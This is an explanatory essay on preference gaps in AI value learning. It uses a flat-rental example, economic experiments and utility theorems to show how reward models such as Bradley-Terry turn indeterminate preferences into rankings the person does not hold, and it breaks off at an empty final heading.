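# Indeterminate preferences as a target for AI value learning

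## What does it mean for a person's preferences to be indeterminate?

Value learning is a family of artificial intelligence (AI) methods that infer what people want from their choices, comparisons or corrections, so that an AI system can pursue it. Learning from such data might work better than writing a goal by hand, because nobody has managed to write down what people value in a form that a machine could safely follow, and even small errors in a hand-written goal can lead to bad results. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most ambitious version, in which a system learns an explicit function that captures what humans care about and then maximises it. Such a system could serve people better than they serve themselves, while a system that only imitates people can at best match them.

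Most of these methods express what they learn in numbers. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A reward function, in the strict sense used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), gives a number to each step a system takes, and the value of a course of action is the sum of those numbers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that utility functions can express more, because they can score a whole history at once, such as one in which somebody keeps a promise. That difference matters little here, so "reward function" will refer to any rule that gives each outcome or course of action one number, which the system tries to make as large as possible.

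In the version of value learning known as the assistance game, a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows. The robot's sole objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, which it is unsure of at first and learns about from the human's behaviour. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe and revise this game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Chatbot developers use a cruder method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the developers train the chatbot to score well on that model. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they prefer. The annotators for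 InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that their feedback was compressed into a single reward signal.

### Completeness

A reward function gives each option a number, so for any two options it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally, even if the person does not. Decision theorists call the corresponding assumption about people *completeness*: for any two options, an agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. In symbols, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, where ≽ means "is at least as good as". *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) discusses completeness as the first of the axioms behind single-number reward, and repeats an earlier observation that it does not allow for incomparable virtues such as justice and mercy.

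Some failures of completeness are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) imagines a person who must choose among five objects and knows that she likes the first one best. She does not need to rank the other four, and may never do so. Other failures affect the choice itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet it would be odd to say that she finds them equally good. A pair of options is a *preference gap* when a person neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good.

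A specification is a *sharp* target for a learner if it ranks every pair of options as better, worse or exactly equal, and an *indeterminate* target if it leaves some pairs unranked. People discussing what the target should be easily assume completeness, meaning that every pair is ranked. In the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant responds to the objection that humans have no true utility function by proposing to rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that makes it optimal. The participant says this works as long as an ordering over the sequences exists, "which seems very reasonable". If people's preferences have gaps, that ordering may not exist.

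### The small-improvement test

A person who prefers neither of two options may find them equal, or their preference may be indeterminate. To tell these cases apart, philosophers imagine improving one option slightly and ask whether it is now better than the other. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the careers were equal, a slightly better legal career, with a little more pay for instance, would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

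The argument starts with a person who prefers neither A nor B. She prefers A+, an improved A, to A, but she does not prefer A+ to B. If A and B were equal for her, she would have to prefer A+ to B as well. So A and B are not equal, and since she prefers neither, they form a gap. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, find versions of this argument for preferences as far back as the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, three decades before Raz applied it to value. They also stress that the argument's structure proves nothing without a case in which all the premises hold.

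### A flat with a good location and a flat with space

Suppose an assistant chooses a flat for a tenant who cares about two things, location and space. Flat A scores 6 for location and 2 for space, while flat B scores 2 for location and 6 for space. A flat's overall score is *w* × location + (1 − *w*) × space, where *w* is the weight on location. Nothing about the tenant, including her habits and what she would say after long thought, determines *w* more precisely than a range of 0.4 to 0.6.

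| Flat | Location, space | Overall score | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2) | 2 + 4*w* | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| B | (2, 6) | 6 − 4*w* | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| A+ | (6.5, 2) | 2 + 4.5*w* | 3.8 | 4.25 | 4.7 |
| (9, 2) | (9, 2) | 2 + 7*w* | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A beats B when 2 + 4*w* exceeds 6 − 4*w*, which happens only if *w* is above 0.5. A therefore wins in half of the tenant's range and B wins in the other half. A slight improvement to A's location gives A+, which beats A at every weight in the range because it has more of one good and no less of the other. A+ beats B only if *w* is above 4/8.5, or about 0.47, so B still wins or ties at weights from 0.4 to about 0.47. As in Raz's careers example, the small-improvement test produces an option that is clearly better than A but not clearly better than B.

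The *admissible set* contains every weighting, or more generally every utility function, that the target leaves open. Here it contains every *w* from 0.4 to 0.6. One option is *determinately better* than another if it is better according to every member of that set. A+ is determinately better than A. Neither A nor B is determinately better than the other, and they are not equally good at every weight, so the pair is a gap. The same is true of A+ and B.

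A conflict between two goods is not enough to create a gap. The flat at (9, 2) is far worse than B for space, but it is determinately better overall because it beats B whenever *w* is above 4/11 (about 0.36), and every admissible *w* is above that. With space held at 2, a flat determinately beats B only if its location score is above 8, and B determinately beats it only if that score is below about 4.7. Wang (2025) makes the general point in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Options are Pareto optimal when none is at least as good as another in every respect and better in some, but many such options still have a clear order, as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake do.

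The exact ends at 0.4 and 0.6 are a simplification. It may be just as unsettled where the tenant's range stops.

### What a gap is not

Exact indifference is the easiest to rule out. If the tenant's weight were exactly 0.5, A and B would both score 4.0, A+ would score 4.25, and she would choose A+.

A gap in someone's preferences is harder to distinguish from a failure to notice small differences than from indifference. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who has one sharp utility function but declines to choose when two options lie within some threshold of each other. They distinguish this from incomparability, which they model with several utility functions at once. A person with one utility function and a threshold can pass the small-improvement test without having a gap. Suppose a tenant has *w* fixed at 0.48 and cannot notice differences of 0.2 or less. For her, B leads A by 0.16,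 A+ leads A by 0.24 and A+ leads B by 0.08, so she notices only that A+ is better than A. Repeating the test with B improved instead reveals that she has no gap. With half a point more space, B leads A by 0.42, which she does notice. This works for any fixed threshold, because a noticeable improvement to the option that really scores higher also makes it noticeably better than the other one. The tenant with a true gap stays undecided whichever flat is improved, because the improved B beats A only at weights below about 0.53.

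The learner's own ignorance can look identical on paper. Suppose the tenant does have an exact weight, 0.53, and the assistant has learned only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The interval is the same, but here a good question would shrink it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* draws the relevant line between a question that has an answer we lack the means to find and a question that is itself incomplete, which no method of inquiry could settle. *What is ambitious value learning?* happens to supply a useful thought experiment, since it allows the learner unlimited computing power and any number of queries to a person. Ignorance should disappear under those conditions. A gap should not. (Learners usually represent ignorance by spreading probability over sharp reward functions, and whether the same device can also represent gaps is a separate matter.)

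Unlimited questioning is complicated by the fact that questions and arguments can change the person who answers them. Another exchange under the same essay raises the worry that someone who hears one convincing moral argument first may end up with different goals than if she had heard a rival argument first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness. The first can be resolved in exactly one way, because the person already had a complete ranking and reflection uncovers it. The second can be resolved in several ways, and nothing determines which. The third cannot be resolved, as perhaps when a person has to rank the loss of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Only the first kind is ignorance of one's own preferences, since in the other two the preferences themselves have gaps.

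Uncertainty about facts is also different from indeterminacy. If the tenant does not know whether a nightclub will open under flat A, she does not know its location score, but she could find out from the council. In the example, she knows the scores, and the difficulty is in the weight. Wang discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would have stayed hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would add to the fight and how his mother would fare without him.

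Preferences can also change without being indeterminate. A tenant with a weight of 0.45 in spring and 0.55 in autumn prefers B in spring and A in autumn, and she has no gap at either time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) addresses such changes, including those caused by the AI system itself. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) divides the difficulties of specifying a target into a dynamic problem (the target moves), an epistemic one (finding out what people want) and a normative one (deciding what the target should be). Preference gaps fit best under the normative problem, because even complete information about a tenant who never changed would leave open what to do with her range of weights.

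Finally, indeterminacy differs from disagreement. Suppose two flatmates, with weights of 0.42 and 0.58, disagree over A and B. Each has a sharp ranking, yet the mathematics can look the same as for one undecided person. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose model Wang adopts, compare a person with a gap to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. But the jurors are a metaphor, and a gap can remain even when everyone agrees. Wang describes ethics experts who agree, with full certainty, that no single set of precise weights for their values is correct, so the learner has no dispute to settle by vote or compromise.

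### Four explanations, and a question

Philosophers explain such cases in four ways. *Incomparability* means no positive value relation holds between the options. *Parity*, a relation proposed by Ruth Chang, means the options are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. *Vagueness* means "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it is indeterminate whether one option is better than, worse than or equal to the other. *Hidden ignorance* means one option is better or the two are equal, but we cannot tell which.

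The small-improvement test does not show which of these explanations is right. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test cannot separate incomparability from vagueness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports critics who attribute apparent incomparability entirely to missing knowledge. A definition can exclude that last view by wording alone. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, counts two things as incomparable in his sense when it is not true that either is better and not true that they are equal, which rules out cases where one of these is true but nobody can know it. If missing knowledge is the right explanation, the tenant has an exact weight, and the range from 0.4 to 0.6 measures only what anyone can know about it.

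The assistant still has to pick a flat. It could close the gap by fixing the weight at, say, 0.5, so that A and B tie, A+ beats both, and the assistant can always rank the flats. But unless hidden ignorance is the right explanation, it would then be acting on a false assumption about the tenant. Or it could keep the gap and use the whole range of weights in its decisions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that this only postpones the problem, because when the system acts it must still weight the values implicitly, break the tie arbitrarily or hand the decision back to a human. Should a system that learns what people want keep the gaps in their preferences or close them?

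## What can people's choices tell a learner about preference gaps?

A system has to find the gaps in someone's preferences before it can keep or close them. Most value learning data consist of choices between options, in which the person always picks one, whether or not they prefer it to the others.

Suppose someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. Wang points out at least three possible explanations for this choice. The person may have preferred Lisbon all along, may have found neither city better and picked one arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard, thought about it, and come to prefer Lisbon. The record contains only "Lisbon", so an AI system trained on such records cannot reliably learn what the person values. Wang calls this the unreliability problem.

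The difference affects what an assistant should do next. If she always preferred Lisbon, it can book Lisbon again. If she picked arbitrarily, either city would do, and the choice is no evidence about how she weighs architecture against cost. If she formed the preference while choosing, she has one now, but an assistant that asked the day before would have found no preference to learn. Asking her many times reveals an arbitrary pick only if her picks vary. If she has no preference but always takes the first option listed or repeats her last choice, she will appear to have one.

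### Letting people decline to choose

Economists have tried to get round this problem by letting people decline to choose. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed subjects at the University of St Andrews 26 menus of two to five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". The experimenters then drew one menu for each subject, asked for a final choice from it, and gave one subject in four the headset. Deferring cost a winner £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while switching away from an earlier choice cost £4 or £6. The fees gave subjects a reason to name a clear favourite if they had one and otherwise to pay the smaller fee to defer.

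The experimenters counted a subject as inconsistent if she chose X from one menu when Y was available and Y from another when X was available. According to their *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"* (2022), 72% of the subjects who could defer (155 of 215) were never inconsistent in this way, against 56% of those who had to choose (73 of 130). Part of that difference may arise because people who defer make fewer choices that could clash. Some subjects in the first experiment may also have deferred to get information, since they could try out the headsets before their final choice. The second experiment removed that opportunity and found a difference in the same direction (74% against 59%), but with only 122 subjects this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences. They also found some evidence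 that the subjects who had to choose became more consistent during the session without receiving any new information, as one would expect if some of them were forming preferences as they went.

An indifferent person has no reason to pay a fee to defer, but the fee does not show which options she is indifferent between. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, addressed this by letting people pick as many options as they liked. The 273 subjects analysed each saw 50 menus made from six pairs of £10 gift cards, and about half of them could also defer for 30p. Two options count as equal for a subject if, whenever both are on the menu, she takes both or leaves both. She counts as undecided between them if she never takes either when both are on the menu. Standard utility maximisation came closest to the choices of 34% of subjects, and models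 with incomplete preferences came closest to those of 22%. None of the models fitted the rest well. Gerasimou could distinguish indifference from indecision in nearly two thirds of the 22%, or about one subject in seven overall. The cards were for familiar local shops and cafés, so missing information is an unlikely explanation for the indecision.

Separating indifference from indecision depends on the person having the option to defer. If they must choose, and will take any option that no other option beats, their choices are consistent with both. More detailed records of forced choices would not help a learner tell which it is.

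In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 online subjects to compare money gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, say they ranked the two "exactly the same", or say "I don't know how I rank" them. As in value learning, the experimenters used each subject's answers to estimate her preferences. They then paid her according to what the estimate implied for a question she had never seen. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate, so a subject had a reason to give that answer when a guess would have distorted the estimate.

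About 39% of subjects answered "don't know" at least once, and those subjects did so in only 3.3 of 50 comparisons on average. Subjects also seem to have distinguished not knowing from indifference. When the experimenters asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% answered "exactly the same" and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". "Don't know" answers were also more common for gambles with very different payoffs, while "exactly the same" answers were more common for similar gambles.

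Most of these subjects' gaps seem to come from their attitudes to risk, not from uncertainty about how often the word is a verb. Nearly half were unsure how often it is, and 43% of them reported a gap, but so did 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave about 300 new subjects the exact odds, 37% still reported one. The experiment cannot rule out that each subject had an exact attitude to risk but could not tell what it was.

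The same subjects also compared the gambles without the two extra answers. In 14% of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that up to 98% of subjects have gaps if such reversals count as evidence of them. I would not put much weight on that figure, because each subject stated about 45 strict preferences, and someone who slipped independently 5% of the time would have a 90% chance of at least one reversal. People do slip in these experiments. When one gamble paid more whatever the word turned out to be, subjects ranked it higher only 89% of the time. Better evidence is that reversals were most common on the questions where other people said "don't know", with a correlation of about 0.8. Forced choices also produced more cycles, in which someone ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

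Other experiments let people randomise. Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), offered a lottery with known odds, a bet with unknown odds on the same two prizes, and the option of letting a random device choose between them. About half of their subjects behaved as if they held a range of probabilities and preferred one option only if it was better across that range. Cettolin and Riedl could rule out mistakes and the misweighting of probabilities as explanations. But these gaps come from not knowing the odds, and learning them might close the gaps, so the result is weak evidence about values. Some people also just like to randomise. *Difficult Decisions* tries to address this problem with a mechanism that bounds the choices that broad classes of complete preferences could produce. Choices outside those bounds tended to go together with deliberate randomising.

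Preference gaps appear more or less common depending heavily on how people can express indecision. In the earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review, about 10% of subjects showed indecision when an answer of "I do not know" meant that the experimenter chose for them, but 87% did when they could mark themselves as unsure and still name their own switching point. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people have gaps about careers or politics. Nielsen and Rigotti expect more gaps in complex choices, but they also think that forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple ones.

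### What a standard reward model makes of a gap

Developers who train language models on comparisons usually fit them with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option X a reward *r*(X) and says that

P(X chosen over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the person chooses X half the time. If X's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The formula is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, a more general model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(*β* × its expected utility). The parameter *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and Bradley-Terry sets it to 1.

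In this model, an even split between two options always means that they have equal reward. The tenant prefers A+ to A but is undecided between either of them and B. Suppose she chooses A+ over A 95% of the time and picks arbitrarily in the other two comparisons, so that both split evenly. No set of rewards can reproduce these choices, because if A+ and A each have the same reward as B, she should also split evenly between A+ and A.

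The fitting procedure still returns an answer, which is the set of rewards that makes the observed choices most probable. With those rewards, the number of wins the model predicts for each flat equals the number it had. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A+ wins 145 times, B wins 100 times and A wins 55 times. The pattern is symmetrical, so B's reward lies halfway between the other two, at a distance *d* from each. The model then predicts that A+ wins a share σ(*d*) of its comparisons with B and σ(2*d*) of those with A, where σ is the logistic function. Solving σ(*d*) + σ(2*d*) = 1.45 gives *d* ≈ 0.66.

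| Comparison | Tenant's choices | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The model produces a ranking the tenant does not have, A+ above B above A, and in doing so understates the tenant's only preference. More data would not help, because the same proportions of choices would give the same fit. The error grows when a system acts on the rewards, because a system that maximises reward chooses B over A every time rather than 66% of the time.

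Worse, the ranking of A and B depends on which improved flat the data includes. Suppose the data contained B+, a slightly larger B, in place of A+, with the same percentages. The best fit would then put B+ above A and A above B. The tenant's attitude to A and B is the same in both datasets, yet the assistant would choose B after training on the first and A after training on the second. Including both improved flats does not fix this. If all the undecided pairs split evenly, the model ranks A and B as equal and predicts that the tenant will choose A+ over B 72.5% of the time. But the small-improvement test has shown that A and B are not equal.

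The same problem arises with other methods. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies a learner that observes, for example, an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The learner assumes that the doctor has one exact trade-off between treating a healthy patient and missing a sick one, and estimates it from the probability of illness at which she starts to treat. If her trade-off is a range, there may be no such probability. She treats when the probability is above a corresponding range, does not treat when it is below, and might do either when it is in between. A learner that must report a single trade-off will still report one, even though she has no exact trade-off.

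### Ties and disagreement between annotators

A developer who compared the fitted percentages with the observed ones would notice that something was wrong, but would find it harder to identify the cause. The two flatmates have exact weights on location of 0.42 and 0.58. Both prefer A+ to A, but the first prefers B to either version of A, and the second prefers either version of A to B. If the developer pools equal numbers of their choices, A+ beats A every time, and the other two comparisons split evenly. The pooled choices almost exactly match the tenant's pattern, even though neither flatmate has a preference gap.

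Datasets for training language models usually pool the choices of many annotators, so this confusion is hard to avoid unless the developer records who made each choice. With that record, repeating questions would help, because each flatmate gives the same answer again while the undecided tenant may not. But a single tenant whose exact weight is 0.42 on some days and 0.58 on others produces the same even splits as one who picks arbitrarily. Economists have long had models in which a person maximises a utility function that varies at random from one choice to the next. The bad fit therefore shows that no single fixed reward function with Bradley-Terry noise produced the data, but it does not show that there is a gap.

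A trained system's uncertainty is no better as a sign of a preference gap. Wang objects to treating choices as hard when the system gives two options nearly equal probabilities, because equal value and plain uncertainty also produce such probabilities.

Suppose instead that annotators can mark a comparison as a tie. The effect depends on how the developer handles the ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both options recreates the tenant's data and the invented ranking. Discarding the ties leaves only the comparisons of A+ with A, so the data don't determine B's reward. If the training procedure also shrinks all rewards slightly towards zero, B ends up halfway between A+ and A, and the invented ranking returns. Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme had a related limit. One version left out the "don't know" answers but still estimated a single attitude to risk for each subject, which implies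 a complete ranking of the gambles.

A developer can also extend the Bradley-Terry model so that ties are a separate outcome, most likely when two rewards are equal and less likely as they move apart. This treats a tie as a sign that two options are close in value, which suits someone who overlooks small differences but not someone with a preference gap. Suppose the tenant reliably prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and marks every other pair as a tie. The model has to place B above A to account for the tie between A+ and B, but it has to place A above B to account for the tie between B+ and A, so it cannot account for both ties.

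### Would a "cannot compare" answer help?

Wang doubts that giving annotators separate answers for "equally good" and "cannot compare" would solve the problem. They would have to distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones and from cases where they are merely uncertain. Wang thinks this takes careful conceptual work that nobody could expect of a whole population, and that a small panel of experts who could do it would not be representative.

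Nielsen and Rigotti's results support half of this doubt. Their subjects had no philosophical training, yet almost all of them answered "exactly the same" rather than "don't know" when both options were the same gamble. That is an easy case, but it suggests that ordinary people can tell indifference from having no ranking. They did much worse with uncertainty. In a further test with 200 people, the experimenters hid some of the payoffs. In one question, people compared a gamble paying $14 or an unknown amount with another paying $14 or a different unknown amount. Here 36% said "don't know" because of missing information, not a preference gap, while 51% said "exactly the same". About half of the subjects also said "don't know" when the experimenters wrote the payoffs as tedious sums. A learner can't infer much from "don't know" if it can mean a preference gap, missing information or unfinished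 arithmetic.

But respondents do not need to distinguish equal options from incomparable ones themselves. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) defines the distinction using only ordinary preferences. Two options are equal for a person if everything she prefers to the first she also prefers to the second, and vice versa. If she prefers neither and they fail this condition, she cannot compare them. The small-improvement test is one way to show that the condition fails, so an assistant could ask the tenant about A and B, then about A+ and B, then about B+ and A, and apply the definition to her answers. She only has to say when she has no preference. The wavering tenant would state a preference each time, so these questions also separate her from the undecided one. If missing facts might explain her answers, the assistant can supply them and ask again, as Nielsen and Rigotti did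 with the odds.

The same approach can measure how large a gap is. Karni and Vierø take the smallest certain sum that a person prefers to a gamble and the largest certain sum that she likes less than the gamble. The size of the gap is the difference between the two sums, which is zero for someone with complete preferences. They also propose payment schemes under which people do best by reporting such ranges honestly.

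I think this answers most of Wang's worry about expertise, though it requires several questions instead of one and relies on people admitting they have no preference. It does not help with hidden ignorance, because a tenant with an exact weight she could never discover might give the same answers as one who has only a range. Whether the first tenant has a gap depends on whether such a weight counts as part of what she prefers, and a learner cannot determine that from her choices.

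## How would a preference-based account specify the target?

On a preference-based account, a person's preferences determine what is good for her. The simplest version uses her actual preferences. If the tenant prefers flat B, the assistant should rent it, even if she prefers it only because nobody has told her about the damp. The idealised version uses the preferences she would have if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them over, so the damp counts against B before she hears of it. Thoma (2026) explains in *The precision fallacy* that some economists measure welfare by preferences because they believe a person's attitudes constitute her well-being, while others do so because they want to respect her autonomy, whether or not she judges her own interests well.

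If the tenant's preferences have gaps, a target copied from them has the same gaps. To give that target to a machine, a developer needs a way to write it down.

### Utility theory without completeness

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between risky prospects satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of one utility function. They themselves had doubts about one of those axioms, completeness. Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He considered all the axioms unrealistic as descriptions of people, but completeness was the only one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

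Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, someone with incomplete preferences still has a utility function that fits them: whenever she prefers one prospect to another, the preferred one gets the higher expected utility. For the tenant, a weight on location of either 0.5 or 0.45 does this. But 0.5 puts A+ above B and 0.45 puts B above A+, and she has neither preference. A single function can match all the preferences she has, but it will also compare options she leaves unranked.

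In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok kept the gaps by using a set of utility functions, U, in place of one. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates and extends their theorem. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms below, there is a set U such that, for any two prospects *p* and *q*,

*p* ≽ *q* exactly when E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*_q*[*u*] for every *u* in U.

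Here E*ₚ*[*u*] is the expected utility of *p*, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. She weakly prefers *p* to *q* exactly when *p* has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. If *p* has the higher expected utility under some functions and *q* under others, she has a gap. Conversely, any set of utility functions generates preferences that satisfy the axioms.

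There are three axioms when the number of possible outcomes is finite:

- **Preorder.** Every prospect is at least as good as itself, and if *p* ≽ *q* and *q* ≽ *r*, then *p* ≽ *r*.
- **Independence.** Mixing two prospects with a third, in the same proportions, does not change how they compare. If the tenant prefers A+ to A, she also prefers a coin toss between A+ and B to a coin toss between A and B.
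- **Continuity.** If a weak preference holds for a series of mixtures that come ever closer to some limit, it also holds at the limit.

Independence is more plausible for prospects than for recipes, since only one of a prospect's possible outcomes will happen. McCarthy and colleagues remark that few people's preferences over proportions of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it. Continuity rules out the preferences of a tenant for whom the smallest gain in location outweighs any gain in space. Leonetti proves that a version of the theorem still holds for prospects over a countably infinite set of outcomes but fails for larger sets. This limit should rarely matter when a computer has a finite list of flats.

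### What the theorem fixes about the tenant

The tenant's admissible set can serve as U, with one utility function for each weight from 0.4 to 0.6. The theorem then gives the same results for A, B and A+ as before, and it also covers risky prospects. A coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 4 at every weight, so she finds it exactly as good as a flat that scores 4 for both location and space, although she cannot rank that flat against either A or B.

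(The theorem counts one more case as a preference than "determinately better" does. A flat with scores of 8 and 2 ties with B at a weight of 0.4 and beats it at every higher weight. By the theorem she strictly prefers it, but it is not better according to every member of the set.)

More than one set of functions can represent the tenant's preferences. Multiplying a function by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes none of her comparisons, and neither does adding or removing a weighted average of other functions in the set. According to Leonetti, two sets that represent the same preferences become identical once each includes all such variants and the limits of sequences of them. A flat's score changes linearly with the weight, so a flat that beats another at both 0.4 and 0.6 also beats it at every weight between them. The functions for those two weights therefore represent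 the same preferences as the functions for the whole range.

The theorem therefore supplies no probabilities for the weights and no common scale for averaging the functions. If an assistant averaged the functions for weights 0.4 and 0.6, A and B would tie. If it first multiplied the second function by 100, which is equally consistent with her preferences, A would score higher.

Her preferences do fix two exchange rates between location and space. Giving up a point of location makes a flat better at every admissible weight only if she gets more than 1.5 points of space in return, and worse at every weight only if she gets less than about 0.67. At any rate in between, such as the one-for-one exchange that turns A into B, she has a gap in her preferences.

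### Peterson's alternative

The philosopher Martin Peterson instead explains indeterminate preferences in terms of the probability a person gives to her own future choice. The tenant, for example, might think there is a 50% chance that she will pick A over B. Peterson questions the common assumption that someone who has a preference knows that she has it and is disposed to act on it.

The two accounts can give different results for the same person. Suppose the tenant always takes the first flat on a list when she is undecided, and knows she does this. If A comes first, she is almost certain that she will choose it, so her preference is close to determinate on Peterson's account. She still has a gap under the multi-utility theorem, because A does not have higher utility than B at every admissible weight.

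Self-prediction is useful because she can report a probability and the assistant can check it against what she later does. But if the assistant also writes the list, it can change her probability by changing the order. An indifferent person would also report 50%, so the assistant would still need the small-improvement test to distinguish indifference from indeterminate preference. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have also pressed an older objection, that a person cannot sensibly assign probabilities to a choice she is still deliberating about.

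### Does idealisation close the gaps?

Actual preferences often break the theorem's axioms. Thoma imagines someone comparing three flats by counting their advantages. The medium-sized flat beats the small one on size and commute, the large one beats the medium one on size and closeness to nature, and the small one beats the large one on commute and closeness to nature. These preferences are circular, so no set of utility functions can represent them in the way the theorem requires. Leonetti offers a more complicated representation that uses a family of sets and does not need transitivity. It could describe the circular preferences, but an assistant would still have no flat to recommend, since each one loses to another.

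So the idealised version serves a purpose even when preferences have no gaps. One might hope that the same process of information and reflection would also close any gaps, by giving the tenant a single exact weight.

Information alone would not do that, because news of the damp changes what flat B is like without changing how much location matters. Reflection could change the weight, but the direction might depend on how the tenant reflects. Suppose she spends a month walking round both neighbourhoods and settles on 0.57, which favours A. If she had spent it measuring rooms and planning where to put her furniture, she would have settled on 0.44, which favours B. If neither month involved a mistake, an idealised account gives no reason to prefer one result to the other. It can treat both as admissible, but then A and B remain unranked. Reflection can even create a gap in this way for someone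 who started with an exact weight.

Eliezer Yudkowsky allowed for such results in 2004, when he proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and would act where those wishes agreed. He used "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or random, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other, as when someone given either of two things would want the other. An admissible set fits spread fairly well, with one function for each place where reflection might end, but it does not fit muddle, for the same reason that it does not fit the circle of three flats.

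A different argument for closing gaps appeals to rationality. If rational people must have complete, transitive and stable preferences, perhaps because others could otherwise exploit them, then an idealised person must have complete preferences, since she is rational. Behavioural economists use this idea in what critics call *preference purification*. They attribute a consistent set of preferences to each person, treat choices that depart from it as mistakes, and measure her welfare by it.

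Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that rationality requires a person to have precise preferences, but denies that this makes her welfare precise. The requirement does not determine which precise ranking she should adopt. If her own attitudes do not determine it either, she could rationally adopt any of several rankings, and nothing yet makes one of them the measure of her interests. Thoma calls the step from "she ought to have precise preferences" to "her welfare is precise" the precision fallacy.

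The same can happen with attitudes to risk. In an updated version of a problem by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain €250 million to a gamble that pays the same sum 89% of the time, five times as much 10% of the time, and otherwise nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of €1.25 billion to an 11% chance of €250 million. Expected utility theory does not permit both preferences if they care only about the money. A person could become consistent by accepting more risk in the first choice or less in the second, but Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which change would better reflect that person's attitude to risk.

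Even someone who has made her preferences consistent may not have a sharp target. Thoma distinguishes two ways of making them consistent. If the tenant comes to care about location to an exact degree, her interests become precise. But she might adopt a weight of 0.5 just to get through the flat search, leaving her underlying desires unchanged. In that case, there is still a good argument that her welfare is indeterminate, but a learner that saw only her later choices would have no evidence of this.

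Unwarranted precision can cause practical problems. If the tenant goes back and forth between A and B without harm to herself, an assistant that has picked one as her "true" preference might interfere for no benefit. Whoever makes the preference precise may also rely on their own values. Thoma notes that advocates of nudging tend to assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier food, and that one method for correcting choices between gambles makes everyone's corrected preferences neutral about risk. As an alternative, she points to a framework by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which ranks options by welfare when someone's choices agree across contexts but leaves them unranked when the choices vary with the context and no clear mistake explains why.

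Thoma's argument rules out inferring from the demands of rationality that the tenant has an exact weight hidden in her mind. A developer can therefore leave the gaps in an idealised target, even if everyone involved accepts completeness as an ideal. The argument does not refute someone who believes in the exact weight on independent grounds, and it does not show how many people have such imprecise attitudes.

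### Are preferences the wrong thing to aim at?

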